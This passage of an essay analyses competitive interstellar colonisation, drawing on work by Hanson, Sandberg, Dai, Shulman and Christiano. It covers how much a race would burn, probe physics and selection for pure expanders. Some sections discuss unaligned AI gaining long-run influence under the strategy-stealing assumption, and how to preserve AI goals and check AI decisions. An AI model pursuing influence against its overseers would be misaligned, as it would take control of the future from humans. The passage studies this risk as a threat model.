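Several of the other limits Hanson names concern risk. He assumes that colonists care only about average outcomes, which is reasonable when each seed meets its own accidents and many distant colonies follow the same strategy, because independent losses average out, as they do in the coin bets. Losses would not average out if a gamma-ray burst sterilised a whole region or if the colonists' wave collided with one from elsewhere. Hanson also left out most of the unevenness of the space between oases, and he did not model property rights, other coordination among colonies, or changes in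 the preferences of colonists who had fallen far behind.

The number of generations also affects how much selection can occur. With hops of 30 light-years, a lineage would go through more than 3,000 generations in crossing the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide. *Space races* contrasts this with settlement by very long voyages, which involves few generations and so leaves much less opportunity for selection.

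The leading-edge rule selects for what colonists do, but Hanson also writes that they would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". Colonists who valued something else, however, could follow the same strategy and postpone what they wanted. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, which extends his argument to the values of civilisations and AI systems, calls this convergent preemptive colonization and treats it as a good reason to doubt that selection on values would be strong. It also points out that if a civilisation fixed its values early and permanently, selection within it would stop, leaving only selection between civilisations.

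*Against the Empire* (2008) objects that humanity can see the danger long before it can colonise anything, so the scenario is almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism and a reason to avoid it. Hanson (2000) had already answered objections of this kind in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, arguing that the colonists might have plenty of foresight and compassion and still be unable to coordinate and commit. He compared them to firms that would all gain by agreeing to raise prices, but would each gain even more by secretly undercutting the others. Foresight would help only if someone could bind every colonist before a few of them got ahead.

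### The 2008 essay and those who stay behind

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of those descendants. He also stated more openly that the method depends on enough variety, stability and generations. He thinks that if even one or two of the original colonists are determined to do whatever it takes to win, enough generations of competition could make up for the lack of others like them.

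The essay describes when coordination might still prevent the race. The crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, it can overrun a runaway colony with later, richer and better-equipped expeditions. As growth at home slows, reprisals become harder, and eventually the runaways are too far ahead for threats or rewards to reach them. In the 1998 result, slowing growth at home is also the cue for the most competitive colonists to leave. If both arguments are right, colonists would become harder to stop at about the time they had most reason to go.

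The later blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* says that a government that foresaw this might forbid all interstellar colonies, but a single lasting failure could undo the ban.

Life at the front would be hard, with almost nothing to spare for luxuries that did not speed growth or travel. Hanson still thinks colonists could find value and happiness in it, as people living at subsistence level have. This prospect is milder than the loss of consciousness that worried Bostrom. Colonists near the galaxy's edge would slow down to build up reserves for the crossing, because useful oases are probably much scarcer outside the galaxy. Dwarf galaxies would be prized places to restock.

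The essay explicitly assumes that defenders have the advantage, even at moderately developed oases. Weapons that destroy an oasis from a distance might take few resources to build, but they would not give the attacker the oasis's resources. The essay also assumes that neighbouring oases gain little from developing their resources together. Hanson acknowledges that people far behind human frontiers have recently competed well with people on them, which he attributes to economies of scale. If settled regions in space had similar advantages, being first would be worth less.

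Competition might produce some cooperation. Hanson imagines groups of colonists forming *threads*, each following one path of colonisation up to the front. Members of a thread would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. They would waste less than colonists who competed with everyone, so well-run threads would slowly gain a larger share of the front. Members would still race their neighbours outside the thread.

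The largest change concerns the region behind the wave. Soon after Hanson announced the 1998 paper, a correspondent suggested that some pioneers would mutate into squatters, and that other squatters would follow the pioneers anyway. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it, and in 2008 he made it central. If a few colonists stayed at some of the oases instead of moving on, they would develop those oases and then send out seeds to resettle their empty neighbours. The region that the 1998 paper had left almost lifeless would fill up again comparatively quickly.

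Selection at the front disfavors leaving settlers, but only weakly. In the worked case, a lineage that leaves 1 percent of its resources at every oasis reaches the 10,000 light-year mark about 30 years later than one that leaves nothing, on a journey of 29,000 years. On Hanson's account, the delay could be even shorter, because a lineage needs to divert resources only occasionally, at oases already far behind the front.

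Since settlers can hold what they have, the division of a region long after the wave has passed depends on which lineages were at the front and how often each left settlers. Suppose one lineage makes up 90 percent of the front but leaves settlers at only one in a hundred of the oases it reaches, while another makes up 10 percent and leaves settlers at every oasis it reaches. The second ends up with about 92 percent of the region. A lineage that cared only about staying in front could therefore win the race but keep very little of the ground it crossed. An expansion maximiser that also cared about holding resources would presumably leave settlers too.

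Hanson expects these settlers' habits to be somewhat arbitrary, because competition at the front did not shape them. They might build long-lasting civilisations, or do something no one today would recognise as worthwhile. Selection among the settled colonies could eventually favour some ways of life over others, but he did not try to work out which. In this version of the model, competition strongly affects who settles a region but has much less influence, at least for a long time, on what they do there.

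His later work keeps the full region but drops the burnt one. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues model alien civilisations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and disappear only if another such civilisation displaces them. They make a looser form of the selection argument, that repeated episodes of expansion have often favoured behaviour that promotes further expansion, mostly regardless of individual motives. They allow that the chance of any one civilisation expanding this way may be tiny, but the few that do could still have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

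## How much of the resources a race would burn

Hanson named his 1998 paper after a burning commons, but neither it nor the 2008 essay estimates what fraction of the resources colonists would burn. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed this out in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, a LessWrong forum discussion. Wei Dai, who corresponded with Hanson in 1998, opened the discussion, probably in April 2026. Ord thinks Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources. Colonists might use most of the starlight emitted during the race, which is a tiny part of all the light the stars will ever emit. Ord used to think that uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he puts the chance at about 30 percent.

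In the worked case of Hanson's model, colonists stay 27 years at each star. In that time the Sun emits about three billionths of the light it will emit in its lifetime, or about two trillionths of the energy its mass contains. To use up a large fraction of a star's energy, colonists would need a way to release the energy in matter much faster than stars do, and a reason to use it. Dai suggests dropping matter into small black holes, which turn it into radiation. Ord expects that consuming a star's long-term energy quickly would be difficult.

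The answer matters for the argument in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with 99 percent of the influence. But that share is worth little if most of the universe's resources have been destroyed. Christiano thinks today's choices hardly affect the total, since they change the date of settlement by decades and astronomical events take vastly longer. Dai objects that actors can burn resources to grab a larger share, so the total depends on how they compete. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a reply. His understanding was that a very small fraction of the resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, and that burning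 more wouldn't help. He added that he had not looked into it seriously.

### What speed costs

Anders Sandberg worked through the physics in his 2018 report *Space races*. He assumes that a mature civilisation can convert matter freely into energy, so his racers have far more power available than starlight would give them. Suppose they turn a fraction f of their mass into probes and use the rest as launch energy. Each kilogram of probe then gets the energy of (1 − f)/f kilograms of matter. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed approaches that of light. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and the speed is

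v = c√(1 − f²)

Stopping takes more resources, because a probe that brakes with its own rocket has to carry the fuel all the way. Even with a perfect engine, which turns its fuel entirely into light, the probe must be several times as heavy as its payload. The table applies Sandberg's formulas to a trip of 1,000 light-years.

| Fraction of mass made into probes | Speed | Mass used per kg of probe | Mass used per kg of payload, with braking | Years of travel |
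|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6c | 1.25 kg | 2.5 kg | 1,667 |
| 0.5 | 0.87c | 2 kg | 7.5 kg | 1,155 |
| 0.1 | 0.995c | 10 kg | 200 kg | 1,005 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995c | 100 kg | 20,000 kg | 1,000 |

Raising a probe's speed from 0.6c to 0.87c triples the mass used per kilogram of payload and saves about 500 years. Raising it from 0.995c to 0.99995c multiplies the mass used by a hundred and saves five years. With less efficient engines, the mass needed rises steeply at much lower speeds. To stop from 0.87c, a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 kg of probe for each kilogram of payload, so racers with only fusion rockets would travel more slowly or find another way to brake, such as a magnetic sail.

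Dust and gas also limit a probe's speed. At 0.87c, a speck of 2.5 millionths of a gram strikes with enough energy to break every chemical bond in 3.4 kg of diamond. Sandberg takes that as roughly the worst collision a 3.4 kg probe could survive, so heavier probes can fly faster. The thin gas between the stars becomes a beam of protons, which at 0.87c delivers 46,000 watts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube would reach 1,800 K, about the melting point of iron, at a γ of 12, or 0.997c. A thin rod flying end-on could reach a γ of 96. These limits assume ordinary molecular matter and would not apply to sturdier structures, if anyone can build them.

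The heat limit also caps the resources a racer can usefully use for speed. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at around 10²². Sending a tonne of payload to each of them at the cube's top speed would take about 3 × 10²⁷ kg, or one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. A thousand rivals doing this would use about one and a half times the mass of the Sun. If probes could instead reach a γ of 100 million, where even the universe's faint background radiation becomes dangerous, a civilisation would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as the one it needs for 0.87c. A single solar system is enough for 0.87c. On these figures, Greenblatt and Ord are right about speed.

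### Gathering before the dash

A racer can also go faster by collecting more mass before it leaves. In an example in *Space races*, two groups race to a place 200 light-years away. The first holds 80 percent of a solar system's resources and makes the mistake of leaving at once, without gathering more. It travels at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The second group, which has less, can reach only 0.55c and would arrive after 361 years. If it first spreads to nearby stars and pools what it finds there, it can arrive after 214 years. Fewer than 7 years of gathering would not be enough to win, and more than 40 would leave the rival too far ahead. Sandberg's formula puts the best gathering time at about 12 years, when the second group holds nearly five solar systems' worth of matter.

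Burning five solar systems to arrive 26 years earlier may be less wasteful than Hanson's title suggests. At the density Sandberg assumes, a sphere 200 light-years in radius contains the equivalent of about 134,000 solar systems, so the winner burns about 0.004 percent of what lies within that distance. The example is also extravagant, because its speeds imply that the probes together weigh about as much as a solar system.

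Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies delaying launch by a year. Sandberg infers that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stopped improving, although a weaker group would have reason to launch early and in secret. Refuelling stops extend a probe's reach because the expansion of the universe gradually reduces its speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at 0.5c could eventually cover about 4 billion light-years without stopping, or about 7.5 billion with a stop every billion years, which would put more than six times the volume within reach. The stops use few resources because only one probe, plus some spares, has to leave each one.

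Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with two exceptions that both concern the number of probes. The first is a route so dangerous that a great many probes must leave for one to arrive, as at Hanson's frontier. The second is a contest among rivals who have all reached the speed limit. Since none can go faster, each sends more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, in the hope that one of its own arrives first.

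### Two players and two galaxies

Dai's argument is a version of the lottery case. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion had objected that beyond some number of nines, going faster brings no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted this but thought actors could still gain by sending more colony ships, along with warships to escort them. He offered a toy model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it to win shares of a second galaxy. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

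U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

The first term is what A keeps of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. Each extra unit that A spends reduces the first term by one unit and raises the second at the rate b/(a + b)², so A keeps spending until that rate falls to 1. B faces the same choice, so in equilibrium a = b and the rate is 1/(4a). Setting this rate to 1 shows that each player spends 0.25.

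They divide the new galaxy equally, as they would have if each had spent the same trivial amount. But each ends with 0.75 galaxies instead of nearly 1, so a quarter of the total is lost. Neither can do better by cutting its spending alone. If B spent only 0.01, A's best reply would be to spend 0.09 and take nine tenths of the new galaxy.

Dai's model is a clear case of a wasteful race, but the result depends on the assumption that shares are proportional to spending, which Dai did not defend in the exchange. A more general version, which is not Dai's, has n players and makes each one's share proportional to its spending raised to a power r. An actor that spends twice as much as a rival then gets 2^r times as much territory. That is twice as much when r = 1, as in Dai's model, but only 7 percent more when r = 0.1.

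Suppose that all the others spend x. If one player also spends x, a little more spending raises its share at the rate r(n − 1)/(n²x). Setting this equal to 1 gives x = r(n − 1)/n², so the total that all n players burn is

r(n − 1)/n

of the prize.

| r | Extra territory from spending twice as much as a rival | Burnt by 2 players | Burnt by 10 players | Burnt by very many players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
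| 0.001 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players and close to 1 for many. At that limit, the players together burn as much as the prize is worth. Above it, a player would do better to spend nothing than to match the others, so equal spending is no longer an equilibrium. The formula also assumes that players own what they spend.

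Going from two players to a great many only doubles the loss, while changing r, which measures how steeply territory gained rises with effort, can change the loss a thousandfold. The disagreement between Dai and his critics is therefore mostly about r.

### What the exponent might be

When racers compete on speed alone, r depends on where they start. If two racers set out from opposite ends of a long row of stars and each keeps what it reaches first, their shares are proportional to their speeds. With perfect engines, going from 0.995c to 0.99995c takes a hundred times the resources and raises the speed by half a percent, so r is about 0.001 and the two racers burn about a twentieth of a percent of the prize. With fusion rockets at around half the speed of light, using about twelve times the resources would raise the speed to 0.68c, so r is about 0.12 and the racers burn 6 percent. Worse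 engines therefore make a race for speed more wasteful, up to a point.

If both racers start from the same place and want the same star, the faster one takes everything, however small its lead. No finite r describes this. Each racer would keep committing more resources than the other until one gave up or both reached the speed limit set by dust and heat. That limit saves resources, because a racer that has reached it can't use any more to go faster, and reaching it takes few resources compared with those of a star. Once both racers are at the limit, chance decides which one wins. If every probe is equally likely to arrive first, a racer's chance of winning is proportional to its number of probes, and r is 1, as Dai assumed.

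Even then, racers can't burn resources they don't yet hold. In Dai's model, the prize is as large as the players' initial holdings. If the prize were instead a thousand galaxies and the two players started with half a galaxy each, each would want to burn 250 galaxies but could burn only the half it owned. Together they could burn at most one galaxy out of 1,001. The participant who doubted the nines made a similar point. Most matter lies between the starting point and the farthest reaches of the universe, and by the time colonists have reached that matter and begun to harvest it, the frontier is probably far away.

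Dai replied that direct flights may have a maximum useful range, perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies in the middle would then still find unclaimed targets at the edge of their range, and if they could convert stars to energy quickly, they could use the resources of each new galaxy to fight over the next. Along a row of a hundred galaxies, two players with r = 1 would together burn half a galaxy at each of 99 steps, or nearly half the total. The length of a hop therefore affects how much a race burns, as well as how much selection it allows. Ord thinks colonists could probably reach all the stars in one galaxy in one or two hops, but he is less sure about settlement between galaxies.

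Dai suggested to Hanson in March 1998 that where colonists of common ancestry hold large regions, the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors relatively untouched. If colonists burned everything within 10 light-years of the edge of a region 1,000 light-years in radius, they would lose about 3 percent of it. The argument fails if energy from the interior can reach the border in time to be useful there. Hanson thought the colonists of a whole region would still fear falling behind their neighbours.

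### Fleets for every system

Ord allowed that actors might burn a great deal of their resources by sending more and more spacecraft to win a battle for each newly settled system. He didn't know whether the argument works, and he thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

Over hops of about 1,000 light-years, actors might compete mainly in the size of their fleets. For the same mass, an actor can send a hundred times as much payload at 0.995c as at 0.99995c, and the larger fleet arrives only five years later. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong once estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so the first arrivals would have little time to build defences before a force a hundred times their size appeared. If actors did compete this way, the case for a very small r would no longer apply, because it rests on the speed limit.

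Whether larger fleets are worth sending depends on defence. If a small garrison can hold a system against a large force, r is low for every ship after the first few, and the race burns few resources. *Space races* assumes that claimed resources are safe because an owner able to turn matter into energy could destroy everything it held rather than surrender it, so an invader seeking resources would use some up on the journey and gain nothing. This is plausible for a developed system, but a colony that landed five years ago may be unable to destroy what it holds. As Sandberg notes, an invader that wants something other than resources might come anyway.

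Dai points out that large wars could also destroy or degrade much of what the actors are fighting over. The contest model leaves this out because its prize always survives intact. If a battle between equal fleets ruined a tenth of each system, that loss would be in addition to whatever the two sides had spent on ships.

### Using energy too early

Competition could also waste much of the actors' resources by leading them to use those resources too soon, even if they burned nothing for propulsion. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued for waiting in a 2016 paper on what they called the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals. They assume that an advanced civilisation mostly wants energy for computation. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant.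 The cosmic background radiation is now at about 2.7 K. As the universe expands, the temperature of empty space should fall to roughly 10⁻³⁰ K, and the same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

If they are right, when an actor uses its resources matters far more than how much it burns to go fast. An actor that burned three quarters of its holdings in a race and saved the rest for the cold era would keep a quarter of the possible value, while one that burned nothing in the race but used everything at once would keep about 10⁻³⁰ of it. An actor might well use everything at once if it expected rivals to take whatever it saved. So although Sandberg thinks speed wastes little, he doesn't regard settlement as harmless. Actors far apart can't enforce coordination, so if they lose contact before they have agreed on good ground rules, early conflicts or incentives to consume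 could cause massive losses.

In 2019, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued in a published objection that the calculation implicitly assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy, the disorder that erasing bits produces, only by passing it to the cosmic background. The universe today is full of matter that is far from maximum entropy, and a civilisation can use it to absorb erased bits one for one. This works at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. They also constructed a concrete physical model to show where the informal argument goes wrong.

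The objection seems strong, and it removes the main reason to think that early computation wastes nearly everything. If it is right, the scarce resource is matter that is far from maximum entropy, and a race still permanently uses up some of it. The loss would be the fraction that actors burn, without an additional factor of 10³⁰.

Dai also suggests in the LessWrong exchange that value might grow faster than resources. The entropy of a black hole grows with the square of its mass, so one with twice the mass could absorb four times as many erased bits. If actors valued this capacity, a player left with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1 would lose 44 percent of the value rather than 25 percent. Even dividing the matter peacefully into two equal galaxies would halve the capacity it would have in one place. A war that left the winner with all the remaining matter would preserve more capacity than peaceful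 division, as long as it destroyed less than about 29 percent of the matter. The two owners could preserve even more by pooling their holdings without a war, if each could trust the other with the result.

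## Whether patient actors can keep pace with pure expanders

An actor that wants to build something must eventually divert resources from expansion, which puts it at an apparent disadvantage to a rival that never does. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run consequences of AI, argued in 2012 that a patient actor loses almost nothing, because it can expand first and build later.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. He thought the first could travel at nearly top speed until it had reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn to creating the lives it valued. If the two started out equally strong, the first civilisation would get about half of everything.

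### Expanding first and spending later

The patient civilisation's probes must carry an extra instruction to stop eventually and do something worthwhile. But any probe able to found a colony already needs an AI, star charts and a vast library of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to this data, and that the data might be a tiny part of the probe's mass. For illustration, he supposed that the probe would lose one part in a trillion of its speed. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year and arrive about four days late.

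The figure is similar for a much smaller probe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed a 30-gram self-copying machine and estimated that the data for its AI and blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams. At the storage density of DNA, three billionths of a gram holds about 340 gigabytes. For the same launch energy, adding that mass would slow a probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light by about two parts in a trillion.

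A four-day lead could still decide the outcome if both probes aim at the same galaxy and the first to arrive keeps it. Shulman argues that chance events such as meteorite impacts would outweigh so small a lead. If each probe's arrival time varies randomly with a standard deviation of one year, the expansion maximiser has a 50.3 percent chance of arriving first. If the standard deviation is only one day, its chance is above 99 percent. The launch date probably matters more in either case, since leaving a year late delays arrival a hundred times as much as carrying the instruction does.

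The expansion of the universe limits how far civilisations can spread, which keeps a minute difference in speed from being decisive. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a probe leaving at 99 percent of light speed can reach galaxies now up to about 13 billion light-years away. A civilisation slower than its rival by one part in a trillion would have to travel 10 trillion light-years, about 750 times as far, to fall even 10 light-years behind. If there were always more space to settle, the rival would eventually enclose it.

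The patient actor's descendants must also still share its goal when the time comes to use their resources. Shulman expected digital copying to be far more reliable than biological reproduction, because machines can compare redundant copies and correct errors. If the instructions are a trillion bits long and each copied bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a single copy would pick up about a million errors per generation. If each probe instead carries seven copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, an error gets through only when at least four copies fail at the same place. Over a lineage of 1,000 generations, the chance of even one wrong bit is then about one in 30 million, provided the errors are independent.

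The remaining difference is that an expansion maximiser would burn resources that a patient actor would save. Shulman's examples include dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose findings would help colonists at the front go a trillionth faster for a short time. Patient actors would also burn resources at first, because using up one star early might gain them several more. They would stop once saving a star was worth more to them than using it.

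Suppose a patient actor and an expansion maximiser each hold 100 stars behind the front. Each of the first ten stars an actor burns wins three new ones, and each star after that wins a tenth of a star. The patient actor burns ten and ends up with 120. The expansion maximiser burns all 100 and ends up with 39. If the maximiser's extra nine stars would otherwise have gone to the patient actor, the patient actor ends up with 111, a loss of 7.5 percent. The loss would be larger if burning the last ninety stars won more, so this part of the argument depends on how much territory an actor can gain by burning more stars.

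Shulman expected the return on further expansion to fall as space fills up, because a new colony has fewer places left to send anything. Seven eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius, so most colonies would be founded when much of the race was already over. A patient actor would have no reason to use up the last colonies' resources on expanding further.

Hanson replied in the comments that an actor which controlled much of the initial frontier could indeed end up with much of what remained unburned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis only after the front had moved too far ahead to be affected. He wrote that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

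That seems right about the probes, but somebody still has to choose to program them that way. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to create happiness in places they would never see. Shulman thought pure expansion would be the harder cause to fund, because the first launches need a huge mobilisation of resources and machines that only spread would attract little support. Hanson's condition about the initial frontier also still applies. Patience preserves an actor's starting share, so one that starts with 1 percent can expect to keep about 1 percent.

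### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano generalised the idea in September 2019. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Shulman's patient civilisation uses a strategy of this kind.

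The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. In some symmetrical games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy as though moving second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof depends on both players having the same available moves and the same goal of winning. Either condition may fail for actors with different values.

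In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai noted that even if humans could gain a proportionate share of influence by copying, that share might not get them most of what they really want, because a destructive race could prevent it.

Copying a strategy also helps only the actors who try it. Christiano accepted that actors who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. If humans hold 99 percent of all resources but invest only a tenth of that for the long run, while an AI invests its entire 1 percent, the AI's share of long-run investment is about 9 percent. That share need not rise further if everyone then grows at the same rate. Dai thought even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano partly shared this worry and was particularly concerned that people might hand their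 resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai's deeper objection concerned AI systems that defer to their users. Such a system also defers to its user's mistakes, including the failure to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the user need only ask for influence to use later and for continued control of it, and could leave the details to the AI. Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow requests when he argued that the system was safe and broad ones when he argued that it was competitive. Dai's objection is a serious problem for competition on Earth, where the winning strategy may be subtle, but it seems less serious for settling empty galaxies, where the strategy is mainly to leave early and go fast.

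### Where copying fails

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed several ways good values might be a disadvantage even for an actor that is trying to compete. Some would slow its expansion, while others would matter mainly in a conflict.

If burning more resources speeds up expansion, an actor that burns what others would save will expand faster than they do. An actor that doesn't stop to reflect may also get ahead. Suppose a careful civilisation spends 1,000 years working out what it wants before it launches. Because the universe is expanding, the delay reduces the volume it can reach by less than a millionth. But a rival that leaves at once from the same place, at the same speed, will reach every galaxy 1,000 years earlier.

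The careful civilisation could avoid this by launching its probes before deciding what they should do. Shulman noted that the probes could be programmed to obey orders sent after launch. There may be plenty of time to write those orders. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe at 99 percent of light speed takes about 100 million years longer than a radio message to cover 10 billion light-years, so its makers could deliberate for most of that time and their message would still arrive first. Before launch, they would need to be sure only that the probes would obey. A mistake about that would be very serious, because nobody could overtake the probes to stop them.

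An actor can also expand faster if it doesn't care about *value drift*, the gradual change of an actor's goals over time or across its successors. It saves the time and resources that other actors spend checking their successors' goals.

Moral constraints matter more in conflict than in expansion through an empty galaxy. An actor that refuses to lie or steal gives up little there, because it has nobody to deceive or rob, but it could lose a great deal before launch, when rivals compete for the same factories and launch sites. Moral constraints would directly affect expansion only if the fastest method were objectionable, for instance if it required vast numbers of suffering minds.

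Fragile dependants are a similar case. A civilisation that must keep biological humans alive can send out probes with no humans aboard, so its expansion need not slow down, but an enemy can attack the humans at home or hold them hostage. Dai described a related disadvantage in bargaining. If only one party can credibly threaten to destroy everything, it gets better terms without ever carrying out the threat. The more cautious or altruistic party cannot make the same threat credible without becoming willing to take the same risk.

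Carlsmith added that expansion maximisers could force patient actors into an arms race that no agreement would end. How bad this would be depends on how easily actors can defend their resources. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and so estimated that leaving expansion maximisers unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The commenter argued that an attacker must send its forces a very long way, while whoever got there first can protect a system with a small fraction of its resources. The commenter had some doubt about this, because the most efficient structures in space may be large and unable to dodge, so protecting resources would mean using them less efficiently.

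Carlsmith admitted that he could pick the rival that would be hardest to match. A real rival might have constraints or dependants of its own. Good values would probably be a disadvantage against some possible competitors, but a patient actor has to keep up only with the competitors that actually arise.

### Why the number of generations matters

A small advantage in speed or numbers becomes decisive only when it is repeated over many generations. Hanson derived his leading-edge rule for a wave that has already passed through a great many of them. The table shows the share of all colonies that an actor would hold if it started with 1 percent and left slightly more surviving colonies per generation than its rivals.

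| Advantage per generation | After 3 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.003% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 2.7% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last column roughly corresponds to crossing the Milky Way in the short hops of Hanson's worked case. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a scheme with hops of about 100 light-years, so a crossing would take about 1,000 hops. Armstrong and Sandberg thought two or three hops would be enough to settle every star within reach.

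"Eternity in Six Hours" argues that a civilisation could launch probes at every reachable galaxy almost at once, using a few hours of the Sun's output, instead of hopping from star to star and gathering resources at each stop. A probe coasts between launch and braking, so a more distant target takes longer to reach and adds some risk of collision, but needs little extra energy. On arrival, each probe would build solar collectors around a star and send new probes to nearly all the other stars in its galaxy.

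Over only three generations, an actor would have to leave 4.6 times as many colonies as its rivals in each generation to grow from 1 percent to half of the total. Toby Ord therefore doubts that settling a galaxy would select for pure expanders in the way Hanson described. An actor could still gain a large share in one launch by sending far more probes than anyone else, but patient rivals can choose to commit as many resources, and the gain doesn't depend on selection over generations.

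Whether long hops are possible depends on the danger per light-year. In Hanson's worked example, about a third of the seeds survive each 10 light-years, so a hop of 1,000 light-years would take about 10⁴³ seeds for one to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates for dust between galaxies imply the same proportion of losses over about 4 billion light-years rather than 10. Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, so they thought launches to other galaxies might need staging points outside the Milky Way. However, probes travelling within the galaxy can go more slowly and survive larger impacts.

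Settlement between galaxies is harder, partly because speed determines how much an actor can ever reach, which gives even an actor without rivals reason to go fast. A slow probe that survives long enough can reach any star in the Milky Way, and without competitors it loses only time. But the expansion of space puts some other galaxies permanently out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes can reach about 116 million galaxies if they leave at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.1 billion at 99 percent.

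Fast probes also need more spares. For probes at 99 percent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the longest flights would need about 31 per galaxy, and they allowed 40. This assumes that a probe can fold into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. The number needed rises exponentially with both cross-section and distance. If unshielded probes had a cross-section of ten square centimetres, about 700 trillion would have to be launched for one to survive the longest flight, but only 31 for a flight a tenth as long. Bulky probes might therefore have to stop on the way, and each stop adds a generation.

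Dai suggests that colonists might be able to travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies in one hop, which would add many more generations of colonies. Bright galaxies are on average about 14 million light-years apart, so reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take about 100 hops. An advantage of 1 percent per generation would still make little difference, but one of 10 percent would raise an actor's share of the colonies from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

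### Keeping the same goal through many copies

More generations also give goals more chances to change. In the toy model of *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), each generation of probes works a little less well than the last, and reproduction stops after 45 generations. With hops of 5 light-years, such a lineage would die out about 225 light-years from home. But the model assumes a fixed loss in each generation, which error correction is meant to prevent.

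The 2012 scheme would require about 400 billion replications to explore the galaxy, and its proponents were reassured that a human lifetime involves far more cell divisions, about 10¹⁶. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) rejects that comparison because a single probe would contain many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. But it also notes that, unlike the products of blind evolution, the probes would be carefully designed.

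Reliability has to hold across the whole population. The seven copies that protect one lineage for 1,000 generations would still let through about 14 wrong bits in 400 billion replications. Nine copies would reduce the chance of any wrong bits to about one in 20,000. Most errors would be harmless, but a single harmful one might spread. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) uses predator-prey equations to model probes that mutate and start consuming the original kind. In the model, the mutants drive the originals extinct and spread through the galaxy. This assumes that the mutants can catch the originals, which is doubtful according to the 2013 paper because both kinds would have the same top speed.

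A mutation could also make colonies that have stopped expanding start again. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) simulated a wave of colonization that halts when colonies that don't expand surround all those that do. Giving every colony a small chance of changing its behaviour restarted the wave.

An AI may stop acting on a goal in the same way even if the goal is stored perfectly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. If an AI's goals sat in a file separate from the rest of its mind, keeping enough copies of the file would nearly solve the problem. The problem is harder if the goals are mixed up with everything else the AI has learned, because learning something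 new could change them. Its makers could then restore earlier versions of it or have other copies check its decisions.

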